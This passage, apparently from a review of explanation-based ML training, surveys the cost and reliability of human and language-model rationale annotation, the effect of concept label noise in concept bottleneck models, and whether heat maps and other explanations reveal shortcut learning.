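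To use the highlights, Zaidan and colleagues made copies of each review with one highlighted phrase deleted, and trained the classifier to be less confident about the copies. With the largest training set, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%.

*ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the timing with 178 online workers and shorter film reviews. Workers took 141 seconds to label a review, 110 to highlight words for a given label, and 263 to do both. Adding highlighting again nearly doubled the labelling time, but this time combining the two tasks saved no time. The online workers took longer over a short review than Zaidan's annotators took over a full one, so their times may include pauses.

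Joshi and colleagues also compared spending annotation time on highlights with spending it on new labels. Starting from 1,000 labelled reviews, half an hour is enough to highlight words in 16 of them, and 24 hours is enough to label 615 new ones. On average, both led to similar accuracy. This comparison is biased towards highlights, because the new labels came from different workers than the original ones and barely helped with less than 24 hours of work. With 48 hours, labels helped more on one test, which counts a review as correct only if the model also gets slightly edited versions with a different meaning right. The score was 71.8% with no extra work, 73.4% with highlights and 77.1% with labels.

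Word lists can replace some human highlighting. When the researchers automatically highlighted every word that appeared in general lists of emotional language, accuracy on long film reviews was 95.8%, versus 95.5% with human highlights and 89.8% with none. But on tests of specific language skills, most models trained with the lists failed more often than the ordinary model.

### Expert time and long concept lists

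Experts cost much more. DeYoung and colleagues hired four medical professionals to mark all the evidence for an answer in reports of clinical trials. Each report took 31 minutes and cost $13. At that rate, having one expert mark each of 10,000 reports would take about 5,200 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work, and cost $130,000.

The price of explanation labels depends heavily on how complete they must be. In *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019), doctors took 2.54 minutes to answer a question about a trial and mark supporting text, which cost 58 cents. Writing the question cost another 99 cents, and checking the answer cost 27 cents.

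The work of labeling concepts grows with the number of concepts. If we assume an annotator needs two seconds for each of CUB's 112 attributes, one photograph would take almost four minutes and the 4,800 training photographs about 300 hours. A radiologist judging the width of a joint would need more than two seconds. Hybrid methods are appealing because experts label only about 1% of the images and the method spreads those labels to the rest.

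### Different reasons for the same answer

Zaidan and colleagues' annotators agreed on the label for 92% to 97% of the film reviews, but much less on the reasons for it. When two of them chose the same label, between 40% and 80% of one person's phrases overlapped with at least one phrase the other had highlighted. Part of the gap arose because some annotators highlighted more than others, with averages ranging from 5 to 11 phrases per review. Most of each person's phrases were also marked by at least one of the other three annotators.

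Several rationales can be correct because texts and images often contain more evidence than an answer needs. Suppose a review praises "superb acting" and "a gripping plot", and one annotator highlights the first phrase while another highlights the second. Either phrase is enough to show that the review is positive, but the annotations don't overlap, so a loss based on one annotator's marks penalises a model for using the other's.

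The instructions given to annotators also affect the labels. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) asked people to mark a word in a question if removing it would make them less confident in their answer. If two phrases are each enough to fully convince someone, that person should mark neither, because removing one would still leave the other. The same study had members of six demographic groups choose their own answers before explaining them. Most datasets instead give annotators the official answer, so some have to justify an answer they would not have chosen.

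How much annotators agree on which words matter varies with the subject. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) of 0.84 for sentiment, 0.64 for grammar and 0.46 for hate speech. For sentiment and grammar, the annotators were checking highlights that a language model had made, and starting from the same draft probably raised their agreement.

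Even checking an explanation is partly subjective. In *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (2026), five people predicted grammatical features of languages from written evidence and then judged whether a model's explanation contradicted that evidence. Their agreement, on a similar scale, was 0.89 for the predictions and 0.42 for the judgments about contradictions.

Majority votes discard this variety. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares people's moral judgments with those of language models, uses a majority vote for the answers but keeps the full distribution of reasons. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) proposed a statistical model of how a particular annotator chooses which phrases to mark, so that training can treat the marks as clues to what matters rather than as a complete list.

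### What wrong concept labels do

Disagreement is harmless if both people are right, but some labels are wrong. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage from wrong labels by randomly flipping a share of the concept labels in CUB before training.

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy after correcting every concept |
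|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Species accuracy drops sharply while concept accuracy falls slowly. With 112 concepts, 96.5% accuracy means about 4 mistakes per photograph, and 85.4% means about 16. About 23% of the concepts accounted for most of the decline in concept accuracy, and this group included all five of the most influential concepts for 189 of the 200 species.

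Park and colleagues suggest that labeling errors affect rare concepts most. When few photographs have a concept, false "yes" labels can outnumber correct ones. If 5% of photographs have a concept and 10% of the labels flip, 4.5% of photographs get a correct "yes" and 9.5% a false one, so only about a third of the "yes" labels are right. If 40% flip, only about one in 14 is right. These errors matter because rare concepts are often the ones that distinguish a species.

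Correcting concepts by hand can't fully repair a model trained on noisy labels. At 40% noise, the model with every concept corrected was still less accurate than the model trained on clean labels with no corrections, probably because its head had learned from the same bad labels. Models trained on noisy labels were also more sensitive to mistakes made during the corrections.

The damage was smaller on a dataset of animals, where flipping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 82.3%. To reduce the damage, Park and colleagues used a training method that favours weights whose loss changes little when the weights change slightly. It added about 4 points on CUB at 20% noise but only 1 point at 40%. It also added almost 5 points with clean labels, so its benefit isn't specific to noisy labels. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*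 (2025) reports better results in similar tests from replacing the usual concept loss with a preference-based one.

Real labeling errors tend to repeat, unlike random flips. If CUB's labels give every female of a species the male's plumage, the same error recurs for each female, and adding more photographs will not average it out.

### Which reasons help a model learn

A correct rationale can also be unhelpful. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) studied BERT on MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset. The model got 68% of the answers right from the full text and 74% from only the sentences that people had marked. Of the 26% it got wrong from the marked sentences, it got 27% right from the full text. These figures imply that hiding the unmarked text corrected about 13% of all answers and turned about 7% from right to wrong.

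The marked text lost its advantage once about 40% of its words were missing, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. At least on this dataset, an annotator who is unsure about a sentence should therefore usually include it.

Training a selector network to copy the marks gave an accuracy of 67.0%, compared with 68.1% for ordinary BERT. Carton and colleagues reached 71.2% with a version that penalised omissions more heavily, selected whole sentences and tagged the unmarked text instead of hiding it. But the predictor in this version can still read all the text, so the selection no longer limits what the answer depends on. Ignoring rationales from which the model could not get the right answer did not help, possibly because this left less training data.

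Errors in written reasons can matter less when every example follows the same procedure. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) trained a language model to decide whether two numbers in company reports refer to the same fact. The model first learned from reasons written by professional annotators and then from rewards for correct answers. Corrupting 25% of the reasons, or using 1,000 instead of 10,000, made little difference. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learns the procedure: find both numbers, work out what each one measures, match the companies and dates, and compare. They do not expect this to hold for problems that each need a different approach, such as varied mathematics questions.

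### Faults that nobody has noticed

People can mark an explanation as incorrect only after they notice the fault. Tao and Shokri argue that stating the right reason while collecting data is much easier than listing every mistake a model might make. Teso and colleagues expect explanations to help users find such mistakes, but warn that uninformed feedback wastes annotators' effort.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the same signal to images of other classes changed its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time.

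Attributions highlighted a visible tag when the image contained one, but they did so even for sound networks that ignored the tag. The researchers compared each heat map with an ideal map showing only the tag, on a scale where 1 is identical. For input gradients on hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.65 for faulty networks and 0.56 for sound ones. For dogs it was 0.71 and 0.76, so the sound networks appeared to rely on the tag slightly more. Background blur was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

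They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. The table gives median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects the prediction.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warned about possible shortcuts |
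|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more cautious about the faulty model, but people rejected it only when they had both a warning and TCAV. TCAV requires someone to name the suspected concept.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, by contrast, that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare such explanations. *Feature salience* (2026) supports the sceptics, arguing that attributions follow how much a feature stands out, whether or not it helps with the task. In a well-known example, a heat map highlighted a photographer's watermark that distinguished pictures of horses from those of cars. If heat maps tend to highlight watermarks even when they don't help with the task, this was weaker evidence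 of a shortcut than it seemed.

A heat map also cannot show a shortcut that is missing from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep from an artificial patch. When it misclassified an image without the patch, Grad-CAM did not reveal the shortcut, but tracing the prediction back to the training images did. Other shortcuts are invisible to people. Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, note that networks can predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays or brain scans in which people see no sign of it. Their method uses statistics to find regions linked to such an attribute, but someone has to choose the attribute first.

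Recent tools look for patterns across many explanations, so people don't have to inspect images one by one. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages attributions over named parts of images and detects shortcuts that occur in only a small fraction of the images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups similar heat maps when the shortcuts are unknown and vary between images. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) grouped the sounds that explanations highlighted and found a classifier that used laughter to detect applause. The researchers built the datasets to control which shortcuts were present, so these results don't show how many shortcuts a person would find in ordinary recordings.

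A person still has to interpret what these tools find. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), people saw which words a model associated with fake reviews. When they could not work out why a word mattered, they ignored it or made up an explanation that was often wrong. Descriptions of the broader language pattern helped them compare the model's reasoning with their own.

### Language models as annotators

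Language models can mark words for far less money than people can. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested them on marking factual errors in generated text, translation errors and propaganda techniques, and on giving a reason for each mark. These tasks require the same skill of picking out relevant words as marking rationales for a classifier's answer, although the marks are not themselves rationales. The models agreed only moderately with people, though they made errors about as often as skilled online workers did.

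As of October 2026, language models' labels for translation errors still matched human labels less closely than human labels matched each other. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports an overlap (F1) of 0.45 between different rounds of human annotation, and 0.30 to 0.31 between people and each of four language models. The human figure is also low, so part of the models' disagreement with people comes from the ambiguity of the task.

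Models seem more useful for writing reasons when people specify the procedure. Pang and colleagues gave a strong language model the steps for their task and had it write the reasons used for training. Training on these reasons matched the results of training on a human-written set ten times as large. This shows that the reasons were good enough to teach the task, but it doesn't show that the trained model's explanations are faithful.

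A model can give the same answers as human annotators and still explain them poorly. In the study of grammatical features, Llama-3.1-70B's answers agreed closely with the human majority, but the annotators found that, on average, 20.9% of its explanations contradicted the evidence in the prompt.

Another language model can filter out some of the bad explanations. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to judge whether persuasive images supported the explanations given for them. It accepted 247 explanations, and a majority of human judges also accepted 238 of them. It rejected 33 that people accepted, so it works better as a strict filter than as a replacement for human judgment. Each check cost about $0.017, compared with an estimated $0.60 for three people spending a minute each.
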